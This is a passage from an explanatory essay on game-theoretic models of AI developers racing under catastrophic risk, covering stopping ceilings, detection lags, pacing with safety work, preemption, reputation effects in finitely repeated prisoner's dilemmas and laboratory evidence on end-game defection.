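The finding about repetition is surprising, because repeating a prisoner's dilemma normally either helps cooperation or leaves it no worse off. Backward induction from a known end or impatience could explain why repetition fails to help, but not why it would make cooperation worse than in a single round. For repetition to do that, something probably has to carry over between rounds, such as a lead that lets early sabotage bring a later advantage. The abstract gives neither numerical payoffs nor the length of the game, so it doesn't show whether Root's model works this way. In the last version of the model, Root adds risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

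## When the last stage could ruin everyone

In the ten-round game, backward induction starts from a last round in which both developers defect. A disaster that would hit everyone can change that last move. Suppose each further step of development carried a growing risk of ending both companies. At some point a developer would prefer to stop even if its rival had already stopped and it could continue unopposed. Rivals who foresaw this would reason backward from a final stage of restraint instead of defection.

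### The last firm to stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Hassabis said he thought he would. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what makes such coordination difficult.

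In their model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has got, and a disaster would end both firms' profits for good. Only developing the technology creates the hazard, so once both firms have stopped, it disappears and they go on earning from what they have built.

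A firm whose rival has already stopped compares how fast further development would increase its profits with the risk of disaster. If another month of development would raise all its future profits by 3 per cent and had a 2 per cent chance of destroying them, the firm would continue, but it would stop if the chance were 4 per cent. Its patience makes no difference, because the gain and the loss apply to the same future profits.

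Fudenberg and Koh define a ceiling as the first point at which neither of two firms level with each other would want to go further, even if the other stayed where it was. They prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, no firm goes past this ceiling in any subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The proof works backward. Suppose firm B has stopped at or before the ceiling and firm A reaches it alone. A does best to stop there too. Now suppose both reach the ceiling. If A stops, B sees that it is the only firm still developing and stops as well, so A can ensure that both firms end up safe and level. If A continued, it would do worse even in its best case, where B stayed put. So A stops, and B reasons the same way. The argument extends to more than two firms, because each firm that stops knows that the rest will follow until the last one has no reason to continue.

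Unlike grim trigger, this argument doesn't rely on punishment in later rounds. B follows A because B prefers to stop once A has stopped. A known end therefore helps the firms here, since each can predict what the other will do when no later punishment is possible.

The ceiling also requires that stopping be permanent. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if a firm could resume development later, threats to resume could keep a race going beyond the ceiling, although similar threats could also support an agreement to stop earlier.

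### How late the ceiling comes

The firms may take enormous risks before they reach the ceiling. In one of the paper's examples, the firms compete in a contest whose steepness, γ, determines how much market share a given lead brings. A firm that is one unit of technology ahead gets 73 per cent of the market when γ is 1 and 98 per cent when γ is 4.

The total value a firm can compete for grows at a base rate β as its technology improves. When the firms are level, a small advance also increases a firm's profit by winning it a larger share, which adds γ/2 to the growth rate. The hazard of disaster starts at λ₀ and grows at a rate κ. Setting the growth of profit equal to the hazard gives the ceiling:

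ceiling = (1/κ) × ln((β + γ/2)/λ₀).

The table uses a base growth of 0.3, a hazard growth of 0.4 and an initial hazard of 0.2. The leading firm never stops before a monopolist would, so the monopolist's stopping point is the earliest the race can end. The last column is calculated from the total hazard accumulated up to that point.

| Steepness | Earliest possible end | Ceiling | Chance of disaster before the ceiling |
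|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 6.1 | 99.5% |

If the firms could commit to stopping together, they would stop at 1.0 at every steepness. Advancing together leaves each with half the market, so their only gain would be the base growth of 0.3, which the hazard equals at 1.0. When they compete, they go further because each counts the market share it could take from the other. Under backward induction, they do stop at a steepness of 4, but if they go all the way to the ceiling, a disaster will very probably have happened first.

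In some equilibria, though, both firms stop below the ceiling, one early and the other later. In one that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, where a designated firm stops first, this happens once the steepness exceeds about 1.8. In less steep contests, both firms go to the ceiling and stop there together.

The ceiling may also disappear if the technology remains dangerous after development ends. Stopping would keep the danger from increasing but would not remove it. Firms would stop only when their profit growth no longer exceeded λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the hazard, λ′ is how fast it is rising and r is the discount rate. With a hazard growth of 0.4, this expression stays below 0.4. At a steepness of 1, profits grow at 0.8 when the firms are level, so neither would ever have enough reason to stop. Firms already facing a severe risk have less future profit to protect, so they are more willing to increase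 that risk.

### When a stop takes time to notice

A company can easily see that a rival has released a new AI model, but it may not know whether the rival has stopped training the next one. In a second version of the theoretical model, a random detection lag passes before each firm discovers that its rival has stopped. The news rate measures how quickly firms find out, so at a rate of 1/15, the average lag is 15 units of time.

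A firm that stops first is vulnerable until its rival learns that it has stopped. During that time, its own technology stands still while the rival's keeps improving, and the rival's development still risks a disaster that would ruin both. If the rival would take too long to find out, the firm may do better to keep racing.

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, profits grow at a rate of 0.5 with a firm's own technology and shrink at a rate of 0.25 with its rival's. The discount rate is 0.1. The hazard of disaster is 1, so a disaster would arrive after one unit of time on average if development continued. For each unit of current profit, a firm's future is then worth:

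- 10 if both firms stop now;
- 1.18 if both race until the disaster;
- 0.74 if it stops alone and its rival never notices.

Stopping first is a gamble that the news will reach the rival in time. It is worth taking when the news rate exceeds

(discount rate × own growth)/(hazard − own growth + loss from the rival's growth),

which is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15. Below that rate, racing forever is an equilibrium and a disaster is certain to come eventually. Equilibria in which both firms stop still exist, but neither firm can reach one by stopping on its own if it expects the other to race.

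This is a very low requirement. At a news rate of 1/15, news of a stop has only a one-in-16 chance of arriving before a disaster. That is enough because a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as a race. A more dangerous technology would lower the requirement further. If the hazard were 2 instead of 1, the necessary news rate would fall to 1/35, since racing would be worth less and each firm would have more to gain from its rival's response.

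Above the threshold, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping, but each would rather stop second because the firm that waits can keep improving its technology until it learns that its rival has stopped. This creates a war of attrition, in which each firm accepts the losses from continuing in the hope that the other will stop first.

That war is short when news travels fast. With an average lag of 0.01, stopping second is worth only about 0.07 more than stopping first. Each unit of time that both firms spend racing lowers each one's payoff by about 7.5, so a delay of 0.01 cancels the possible gain. More generally, Fudenberg and Koh show that when news travels fast enough, the expected distance beyond the ceiling shrinks in proportion to the average lag. Their proof requires that the hazard stay bounded and that a rival's progress continue to hurt the other firm. These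 results also assume that both firms are known to be rational, since a rival that might never stop would make stopping first much riskier.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

Developers might prefer to slow down and let safety work catch up. The same two economists model this choice in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each firm can choose any speed up to 1 and change it at any time. Safety work advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level safety work can support. Above that level, both firms face a risk of disaster, which can increase as the gap widens. If the firms pause, existing systems stay dangerous until safety work catches up.

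Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means holding capability to the level that safety work can support. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. The paper summarizes the danger in an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety level worth the same as it is under the actual, changing hazard. What the firms do depends on how this compares with two cutoffs:

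- **Below (1 − g)(α − β).** Racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level at the safety level cannot sustain pacing forever.
- **From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α.** Racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **Above (1 − g)α.** Pacing is an equilibrium, but racing in every situation is not.

These are Markov perfect equilibria, in which behavior depends only on the firms' current capabilities and the state of safety work, not on who did what earlier.

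In the paper's example, α is 2, β is 1 and safety work advances at half the maximum speed. The cutoffs are therefore 0.5 and 1. The lower one reflects what the firms gain when both race and their progress partly cancels out. The upper one reflects what a firm gains by speeding up while its rival's speed stays the same.

A simpler calculation shows how these regions relate to the games discussed earlier. Suppose each firm chooses one speed forever and the hazard above the safety level is constant. With the example's discount rate of 3, the payoffs per unit of current profit are:

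| Hazard of disaster | Racing alone (T) | Both pacing (R) | Both racing (P) | Pacing alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

At a hazard of 0.4, the firms are in a deadlock, since both are better off racing. At 0.9 they are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 1.2 they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pace if the other does. The game changes at the paper's two cutoffs, 0.5 and 1. A more dangerous technology can therefore turn a race that neither firm wants to end into one that both would end if they could rely on each other.

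Pacing survives in the middle region because firms can change speed over time. In the paper's example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm starts slightly ahead and level with safety work. If this leader expects its rival to join it in pacing after catching up, it is better off slowing down. If it expects the rival to race whatever happens, slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. In that case the leader races, although the gain is only about 1.5 per cent.

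Above the upper cutoff, a leader at the safety level gains by pacing for a while even against a rival that always races. As long as it stays ahead, its own speed determines whether there is any danger, and the safety it gains is worth more than the lead it gives up. Permanent racing is therefore no longer an equilibrium there, although it still is in the fixed-speed game at a hazard of 1.2.

Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs. If it advanced at three quarters of the maximum speed, they would be 0.25 and 0.5, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would rule out permanent racing. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises steadily as capability moves further above the safety level, faster safety work also makes racing less dangerous, and a racing equilibrium can exist however close safety work comes to the maximum speed.

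Pacing also has to begin early enough. If capability is already well ahead of safety, the firms would have to pause and bear the existing danger until safety caught up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two firms level with each other will race for good if safety work would need more than about 0.12 units of time to catch up, though both would have paced if they had started at the safety level. Firms can therefore lose the chance to cooperate even if neither has reached a decisive final stage.

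### How long a betrayal can stay hidden

Firms can also sustain pacing with grim trigger, in which they punish any defection by racing forever. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat is credible, because racing is a firm's best response to a racing rival. Permanent pacing from the safety level is then a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when, at every point along the way, it gives each firm at least as much as mutual racing.

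This condition has no minimum δ, whereas the minimum in the ordinary repeated game was 0.5. The firms observe each other continuously and can respond immediately, so a firm that starts to race has no time to profit before its rival races too. But the threat of racing does not deter either firm if both are better off racing. Below the lower cutoff, sufficiently impatient firms that start at the safety level race forever in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

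The need for a minimum δ returns when firms can hide their progress. In another version of the model, rivals see a new system only when its developer deploys it, after a fixed lag L. A firm can therefore race internally for that long before anyone knows, and it still has a lead of (1 − g)L when its rival responds.

With a constant hazard, the firms can sustain pacing as long as δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), the standard grim trigger condition. T, R and P come from the table, and δ is the weight the betrayer gives to the period after detection. At a hazard of 0.9, T − R is about 0.017 and T − P is about 0.072, so δ must be at least 0.23. δ equals e^(−2.4L), so it shrinks as the lag L grows. The rate of 2.4 is the discount rate of 3 plus the hazard of 0.9, minus the rate of 1.5 at which a lone racer's profits grow. The longest lag at which the firms can sustain pacing is therefore about 0.61 units of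 time, long enough for a betrayer to build a lead of 0.30.

That limit is zero at a hazard of 0.5, about 0.09 at 0.6 and 0.35 at 0.8. At a hazard of 1 or more there is no limit, because a firm would not gain by racing even if its rival never found out. So the firms can tolerate more secrecy when the technology is more dangerous. The figures are useful only for comparison, because the discount rate of 3 is illustrative and a unit of time is not a year.

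*Cooperating against Catastrophe* concludes that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example to an external evaluator working inside the company. In the paper's model, undeployed systems are harmless. If they could also cause a disaster, racing in secret would bring the danger sooner. That might discourage a firm from racing, but it would give everyone else less time to respond.

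### Shared ruin that deters nobody

In both of these models, greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that in a race for AGI, a disaster that would hit both sides equally may not slow them down at all, however large it is.

The paper considers the moment when a developer could deploy AGI. Deployment costs I. With probability p the system is safe and the developer wins a prize V, and otherwise everyone suffers damage D. In the simplest case the loser gets no share of the prize. The expected payoffs are:

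- for the developer that deploys: pV − (1 − p)D − I;
- for its rival: −(1 − p)D.

The expected damage is the same whether a developer or its rival deploys first, so it doesn't affect the choice between the two. Deploying first is better whenever V exceeds I/p. But deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds (I + (1 − p)D)/p, the same break-even prize as for a nuclear first strike. The paper calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because each developer would deploy to avoid being second, even though it expects to lose by deploying.

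With the numbers used for that strike (an I of 10, a D of 1,000 and even odds of success), a developer would deploy before its rival for any prize above 20, even though deployment would be worthwhile in itself only for a prize above 1,020. With a prize of 500, the developer that deploys expects −260 and its rival −500, while both would get 0 if neither deployed. If the damage rose to 10,000, the suicide region would still start at a prize of 20 but would extend to 10,020.

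The danger can even speed up deployment if each developer thinks its own system is safer. Suppose each gives its own system a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 40 per cent. Each then expects deploying first to reduce the damage by a tenth of 1,000, or 100. That is more than the cost of 10, so each would deploy even if winning brought no prize.

The paper draws a pessimistic conclusion about warning shots, which are smaller disasters that show how dangerous the technology is. If the only effect of such an event were to raise both sides' estimates of D, neither would become less willing to deploy. In the Fudenberg and Koh models, by contrast, learning that the hazard was higher would bring the ceiling forward or help the firms sustain pacing.

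*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a similar trap, which depends partly on the structure of the industry. Firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and spending more on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though they expect to lose by achieving it.

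### Who decides whether to take the risk

Whether the damage cancels out depends on what a developer expects to happen if it waits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the race is already underway and that the rival will keep accelerating, so waiting only changes who deploys. If waiting made it more likely that nobody deployed, the damage would no longer cancel out.

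In the example with a prize of 500, a developer may think there is some chance that its rival will hold back for good if it does so too. Deploying gains the developer 240 after costs, before counting the damage. Waiting avoids an expected loss of 500 if the rival also waits. The developer should therefore wait if it thinks the rival is more than 48 per cent likely to do the same. If D were 10,000, a chance of about 5 per cent would be enough. The size of the disaster therefore matters a great deal once the rival might hold back. The two sides would then be in a stag hunt, and the suicide region would describe only the equilibrium in which each expects the other to deploy.

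Fudenberg and Koh explain why a developer might expect its own restraint to lead a rival to hold back too. In their model, once developer B sees that developer A has stopped, B alone decides whether anyone takes further risks. Continuing would endanger profits that B could otherwise keep, which deters it. This works only if B can see that A has stopped, and if stopping leaves B with something worth keeping. In the other paper, the game ends as soon as one side deploys, so neither side can see the other stop and respond.

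The models also differ on whether anyone can win outright. Firms in the Fudenberg and Koh model earn profits throughout, and a firm that falls behind keeps a share of the market. As their contest gets steeper, it comes closer to a winner-take-all race, and the ceiling rises slowly but without limit, reaching about 13.8 at a steepness of 100. A disaster would be almost certain long before that, so in practice the two models converge as the loser's share approaches zero.

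A sudden decisive victory would change the result more sharply, because it would break one of the assumptions behind the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh assume that once a firm whose rival has stopped finds further progress not worth the risk, it will never find it worth the risk again. A decisive final stage could change that by offering the firm a huge prize a little further on.

Suppose A has stopped, and B can either keep a safe future worth 100 or try for a decisive victory worth 1,000. B would try unless the chance of disaster were above 90 per cent. If A foresaw this, it could not expect stopping to end the race, so it would have more reason to continue. Backward induction from B's attempt to win would then lead both to race.

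Better information could help or hurt because it lets a rival respond sooner. In the models of stopping and pacing, the rival responds by joining a stop or punishing a betrayal. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also argues that verification could help early in a race, because a leader that could see its rival was far from being able to deploy would have time to work on safety. Near the end, though, verification might show the rival that it was about to lose everything, and the rival could then rush out an unsafe system before the leader was ready. The paper calls this breakout instability. It makes the argument in words and doesn't derive it from the formal model.

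One view of verification is about learning that a rival has stopped, which makes it safer to stop, and the other is about learning that a rival is close to winning, which makes it more urgent to act first. An inspection that measured only capability could show that a rival was almost ready, but not whether it intended to continue.

To reduce the danger of a breakout, the paper proposes combining verification with an agreement to share the prize. With the numbers used above, the loser would have to receive about 49.5 per cent for the two sides to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for them jointly. With a much smaller share, they would still race in cases where they would jointly do better to wait. The winner would therefore have to give up nearly all of its advantage when the loser might be unable to force it to share.

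## Doubt about what kind of rival one faces

Cooperation unraveled in the ten-round game because each developer was certain that the other cared only about its own payoff. Suppose instead that B thinks A is probably selfish but might be committed to tit for tat, copying whatever B did in the previous round. Even a small chance of this can give B a reason to cooperate, and a selfish A then has a reason to act as if it were committed. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that such doubt can sustain cooperation through most of a long game, even when everyone knows which round is the last.

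### A rival that might reciprocate

In a game of two rounds, let p be the probability that A plays tit for tat rather than acting selfishly. B will defect in round 2 because it is the last round. A selfish A therefore gains nothing by cooperating in round 1, so it defects in both rounds. B only has to choose its first move. The table shows B's total payoff.

| | A plays tit for tat | A is selfish |
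|---|---|---|
| B cooperates, then defects | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B defects twice | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Against a tit-for-tat player, B gets 3 and then 5 by cooperating first, or 5 and then 1 by defecting first. Against a selfish A, cooperating first gives B 0 instead of 1 in round 1. If p is the probability that A plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first is worthwhile when pR + (1 − p)S is at least P. With these payoffs that means 3p ≥ 1, so p must be at least one third.

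In a longer game, B risks the same small loss for the chance of more rounds of cooperation. Suppose B tests A by cooperating until A defects or only one round is left, and defecting from then on. If A is selfish and defects from the start, B's total payoff is 1 lower than it would be with constant defection. If A plays tit for tat, B's total payoff is 2(n − 1) higher in a game of n rounds. The test therefore has a higher expected payoff than constant defection when p, the probability that A plays tit for tat, is above 1/(2n − 1). This threshold is about 5 per cent for ten rounds and 0.5 per cent for a hundred.

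A selfish A would have no reason to defect from the start against a rival that was testing it. In a ten-round game, defecting from the start would earn A 5 and then nine payoffs of 1, or 14 in total. If A copied tit for tat through round 8 and then defected, it would earn 30. A therefore cooperates early on whether it is selfish or plays tit for tat, so B can't tell from those rounds which kind it faces. B still benefits from the cooperation while it lasts.

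### How long the imitation lasts

Kreps and colleagues' proof compares what a selfish A can gain by defecting with what it is guaranteed if it continues to imitate. The amounts below are measured relative to mutual defection, which yields 1 per round.

Once A does something a tit-for-tat player would not do, both players know that A is selfish. Ordinary backward induction then applies, and both defect for the rest of the game. So if A defects while B is cooperating, A gains 4 in that round and nothing afterwards.

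Now suppose A keeps imitating. With n rounds left, B can expect at least 2pn − 1 by cooperating until A defects. If B defected in the previous round, it must first accept A's retaliation, and its minimum falls to 2p(n − 1) − 2. A tit-for-tat player never finishes more than T − S, or 5, behind its opponent, so by imitating one, A can expect at least 2p(n − 1) − 7. If A cooperates now, it loses at most 1 in this round and has n − 1 rounds left. Cooperating is therefore certain to be better when

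2p(n − 2) − 7 − 1 > 4,

or n > 2 + 6/p. If B sees a 10 per cent chance of tit for tat, a selfish A imitates it for certain while more than 62 rounds remain. At 1 per cent, it does so while more than 602 remain.

Kreps and colleagues conclude that, however long the game is, the number of rounds in which anyone defects cannot exceed a limit that depends on p and the payoffs. Those rounds need not all come at the end. But if the players reach an equilibrium and no other equilibrium would be better for both, neither defects while more than 3 + 6/p rounds remain. In such an equilibrium of a 1,000-round game with p at 10 per cent, they cooperate for at least the first 937 rounds.

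These limits are loose. If B were certain that A played tit for tat, the formula would allow defection in the last nine rounds, although B would defect only in the last one. The theorem also guarantees nothing for a contest shorter than the limit. If rounds last a month and p is 10 per cent, the limit of 63 rounds is more than five years, and rivals could expect a final stage of AI development sooner than that. They might still cooperate, as people often do in experiments with a known end. Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

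Cooperation can last even if B knows that A isn't committed to it. In one of Kreps and colleagues' variations, A is selfish and B knows it, but A isn't sure that B knows. A imitates tit for tat in the hope of fooling B, and B acts as if it were fooled because it gains from A's cooperation. In another, A knows that B knows, but B isn't sure that A does, and the result is the same. The result also holds with further layers of uncertainty, provided that A's selfishness never becomes common knowledge. The heads of two AI companies could therefore each be privately convinced that the other's commitment to safety was insincere, and both still exercise restraint until near the end.

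### Good enough play and simple strategies

Even without any doubt about a rival's motives, players can cooperate in a long game with a known end if they ignore small gains, which the standard assumptions rule out. Radner (1980), in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, applied this idea to firms that limit their output to keep prices high.

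A last-round gain of 2 averages 0.2 per round over ten rounds but only 0.01 over 200, so it is easier to ignore in the longer game.

Radner found that a cartel can last for any given length of time in this kind of near-equilibrium if the industry lasts long enough compared with the number of firms. If there are many firms compared with the industry's lifetime, every near-equilibrium is close to ordinary competition. A member of a large cartel gets only a small share of the joint profit and can earn many times that share by overproducing for one round.

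Few companies develop the most advanced AI, which makes Radner's argument more favorable to cooperation, but a winner-take-all prize makes it less favorable. If the prize is worth 1,000 and a lead raises the chance of winning by 0.2, a company gains 202 by betraying a rival just before the final stage. Even averaged over 200 rounds, that gain is about 1 per round, or a third of what restraint yields.

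The other departure limits how complicated a strategy can be. Neyman (1985), in *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, assumed that each player uses a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines the machine's move, and the rival's move determines which state comes next. In a hundred-round game, tit for tat needs only two states, but cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last needs a hundred, because the machine has to count the rounds.

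*Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* (1995), Neyman's survey of this work, gives the exact result. For any whole number k, a sufficiently long game of n rounds, played by machines with between n^(1/k) and n^k states, has an equilibrium with average payoffs within 1/k of full cooperation. If k is 3 and 1,000 rounds is long enough, the machines can have from ten to a billion states, and each player averages at least about 2.67 per round in that equilibrium.

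A machine with a billion states could count to 1,000, so an inability to count doesn't explain the whole result. With large machines, a cooperative equilibrium has to keep the spare states occupied, for example by requiring the players to remember long codes they exchange at the start. Cooperation becomes impossible again if the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the game.

This kind of limit is unlikely to keep a company from betraying a rival in a known final stage, because the company can simply record the date. The limit might matter more if restraint were built into procedures that the company could not easily change for a single stage.

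### A rival that might never stop

Fudenberg and Koh examine a version of their stopping model in which doubt about the rival makes cooperation harder. Each firm is either rational or of a type that never stops developing, and neither knows the other's type. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier example: 10 if both firms stop now, 1.18 if both race until the disaster, and 0.74 for a firm that stops while its rival never does.

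Two rational firms could stop together at a time they both expect, or one could stop first and rely on the other to follow when it hears the news.

A firm that is unsure whether its rival is rational is tempted to keep developing past the expected stopping time and stop only when it learns that the rival has stopped. This temptation does not exist when both firms are known to be rational. If the rival is rational, the delay risks a disaster that both could have avoided. But if the rival will never stop, the firm avoids a stop that would have put it behind without any benefit.

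The choice depends on the odds that the rival is rational, meaning the probability that it is rational divided by the probability that it never stops. Stopping alone beside a rival that never stops costs a firm 0.44 compared with racing. Let W be the value of waiting for proof when the rival is rational and has already stopped, and F the value of stopping first when the rival is rational. Then:

- stopping together is worthwhile if the odds are at least 0.44/(10 − W);
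- stopping first is worthwhile if the odds are at least 0.44/(F − 1.18).

Faster news raises both W and F. It makes stopping first safer, which lowers the odds needed for stopping first. It also reduces what a side loses by waiting for proof, which raises the odds needed for stopping together.

These thresholds create three zones of trust. At a news rate of 0.5, where news takes two units of time to arrive on average, the zones are:

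- Below an 8.7 per cent chance that the rival is rational, no firm stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- Between 8.7 and 17.4 per cent, rational firms may stop together at once, but racing forever is also an equilibrium.
- Above 17.4 per cent, stopping together is still possible, and there is a limit on how often two rational firms can both race forever. The probability is at most the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds. If the rival is equally likely to be of either type, this is about 4 per cent.

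The effect of faster news is clearest when the odds that the rival is rational are 0.09, or about an 8 per cent chance. The table shows the value of each choice. In the first two columns, a rational rival stops at the expected time. In the third, it stops when it learns that the firm has stopped.

| News rate | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
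| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

At a news rate of 0.3, firms that expect to stop together have no reason to wait. Above a rate of about 0.43, they do better by waiting, so stopping together is no longer an equilibrium. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only at a rate of about 1.79. Between these two rates, no firm stops in any equilibrium, although rational firms could stop together if news came more slowly.

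Cooperation is far from assured even at news rates above 1.79. At a rate of 2, stopping first beats racing forever by only 0.02, and under the formula the chance that two rational firms race forever can be as high as 90 per cent. If the chance that the rival is rational is below about 4.7 per cent, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if news travels instantly.

The firms can tolerate such pessimistic beliefs because racing is so dangerous in this example. If the hazard of disaster were 0.6 instead of 1, with a news rate of 0.5, every equilibrium would end in disaster unless the rival had at least about a 38 per cent chance of being rational. Doubt about the rival therefore matters more when the technology is less dangerous.

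### Which doubts help

Doubt about a rival helps cooperation when the best response to the kind of rival a firm suspects it faces is to cooperate. In a long game, the best response to a tit-for-tat player is to cooperate, so a selfish player gains by being mistaken for one. The best response to a rival that never stops racing is to keep racing, so a reputation for never stopping leaves both firms worse off. In Selten's chain store game, by contrast, a reputation for fighting benefits the chain store because it keeps competitors out.

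The same test shows why a small chance that A always cooperates would not help. B could defect against such a rival in every round, and the rival would still cooperate. Rivals have less reason for restraint if a developer might maintain its safety standards whatever they do than if it might maintain them only while they do the same.

A player might also prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting its rival, as in a stag hunt. Kreps and colleagues found that a small chance of this preference can sustain cooperation until the last few rounds, but only if each player thinks the other might have it. If one player were known to be selfish, its rival would expect it to defect in the last round and would defect then too, even if the rival preferred mutual cooperation, so cooperation would unravel. When both players are unsure about each other, constant defection is still an equilibrium, because a player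 with this preference cooperates only if it expects the other to. The possibility that a player uses tit for tat has a stronger effect because it rules out constant defection in a long enough game.

### What restraint reveals when the prize is large

A large prize increases what a player can lose by finding out what kind of rival it faces. Suppose the prize is 1,000 and betraying a cooperative rival gives a permanent lead that raises the chance of winning by 0.2. If B tests A by cooperating and A turns out to be selfish, B loses 201, compared with 1 if there were no prize. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance that A plays tit for tat, and that a selfish A would defect from the start. Testing A then beats constant defection if the game lasts at least six rounds without the prize, or at least 906 rounds with it.

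A's past restraint may also tell B less about what A will do near the end. If a selfish A would cooperate in a given round with probability x, seeing it cooperate raises B's estimate that A is committed from p to

p/(p + (1 − p)x).

Starting from 10 per cent, B's estimate rises to 18 per cent if x is one half, but stays at 10 per cent if x is 1.

A large prize can push x toward 1 if A expects to recognise when the final stage is approaching. Suppose betraying B gives A a lead that lasts only one round. That lead is worth about 10 to A if the final stage has a 5 per cent chance of coming next, and 200 if it is certain to come next. A selfish A would therefore wait for certainty before betraying B, and until then it would behave just like a committed A.

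B may then need more trust than A's record can provide. In the earlier choice between grim trigger and constant haste, with a 5 per cent hazard of the final stage, a prize of 1,000 raised the trust needed for restraint from 3 to 36 per cent. If B started with 10 per cent trust and learned nothing from A's conduct, the prize would change its choice from restraint to haste. B would learn more if A passed up a lead when the final stage seemed imminent, because a selfish A would have taken it.

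## How people behave as a known end approaches

In experiments, people rarely defect from the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end, even though backward induction implies that they should. After some practice, players of a ten-round game typically cooperate for several rounds and defect near the end. They may cooperate because they haven't worked out the game yet, because they hope their rival will reciprocate, or because they prefer to cooperate. The reason matters for rivals who will face a final stage only once, because practice should reduce cooperation that comes from inexperience but not cooperation that comes from preference.

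In most of the experiments, people play a repeated game, usually of two to ten rounds, and then start another with a different partner. The payoffs vary, but rescaling them so that R is 3 and P is 1 leaves the incentives unchanged and makes the results easier to compare.

### Practice brings defection forward

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (1986), Selten and Stoecker had 35 first-year economics and business students play 25 games of ten rounds each. On the rescaled payoffs, a player who defected while the other cooperated got 6.4 (T), and the cooperator got −1.4 (S). The students sat in separate rooms, gave their decisions over an intercom and wrote down their reasons. They believed they would never meet the same opponent twice, but each faced the same five people in rotation.

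The students first had to learn to cooperate. In the third game, only four of 18 pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds and then, once either student defected, both defected until the end. By the 13th game, 16 pairs did. After that, students planned to defect earlier. The round in which they planned their first defection averaged 9.2 in the 13th game and 7.4 in the 25th. In the 25th game, the average was 5.5 in one group of six students and 9.0 in another.

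Selten and Stoecker explained the shift with a simple learning model. A player whose opponent defects first may plan to defect one round earlier next time. A player who defects in the same round as the opponent may also do this, but is less likely to. A player who defects first may wait one round longer next time, because the opponent might have kept cooperating.

Small differences in these tendencies can have large effects. Suppose players plan to defect earlier 10 per cent of the time after both defect in the same round, and later 40 per cent of the time after defecting first. If they plan to defect earlier 26.4 per cent of the time after the other player defects first, a very large population ends up defecting almost entirely in the last three rounds. If that figure is 26.5 per cent, the population ends up defecting in the first three. The model implies that cooperation eventually disappears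 in a small group, because the latest planned defection can move earlier but never later. Selten and Stoecker doubted that this conclusion would hold if the model were slightly wrong, and they left open whether the decline would have continued to round 1.

They thought the results counted against the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, which predicts long cooperation followed by late defection even in the first game, because the students needed about a dozen games to reach that pattern. Learning does not explain the behavior of three students who always intended to cooperate to the end, and whose notes show that they did so on principle.

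### Why some experiments showed the opposite

In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, practice seemed to make people defect later. The first defection came, on average, in round 1.5 of the first ten-round game and round 5.5 of the last. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalyzed this and four other experiments, with 340 participants in all, and ran a new one with over 200 students at New York University.

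In experiments with a known last round, beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice they learn to follow a threshold strategy, in which they cooperate until a chosen round or until the rival defects, and then defect for good. They also learn to choose earlier thresholds. In earlier experiments with eight or ten rounds, between 29 and 47 per cent of play fitted a threshold strategy in the first game, and between 50 and 90 per cent did in the last. As erratic early defections disappear, the average first defection comes later, even if players are choosing earlier thresholds.

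The second change was among pairs who cooperated in round 1. In one of the new eight-round treatments, the most common round for their cooperation to break down moved one round earlier with every ten games. The older studies therefore seemed to conflict largely because they measured defection differently and ran for different lengths of time.

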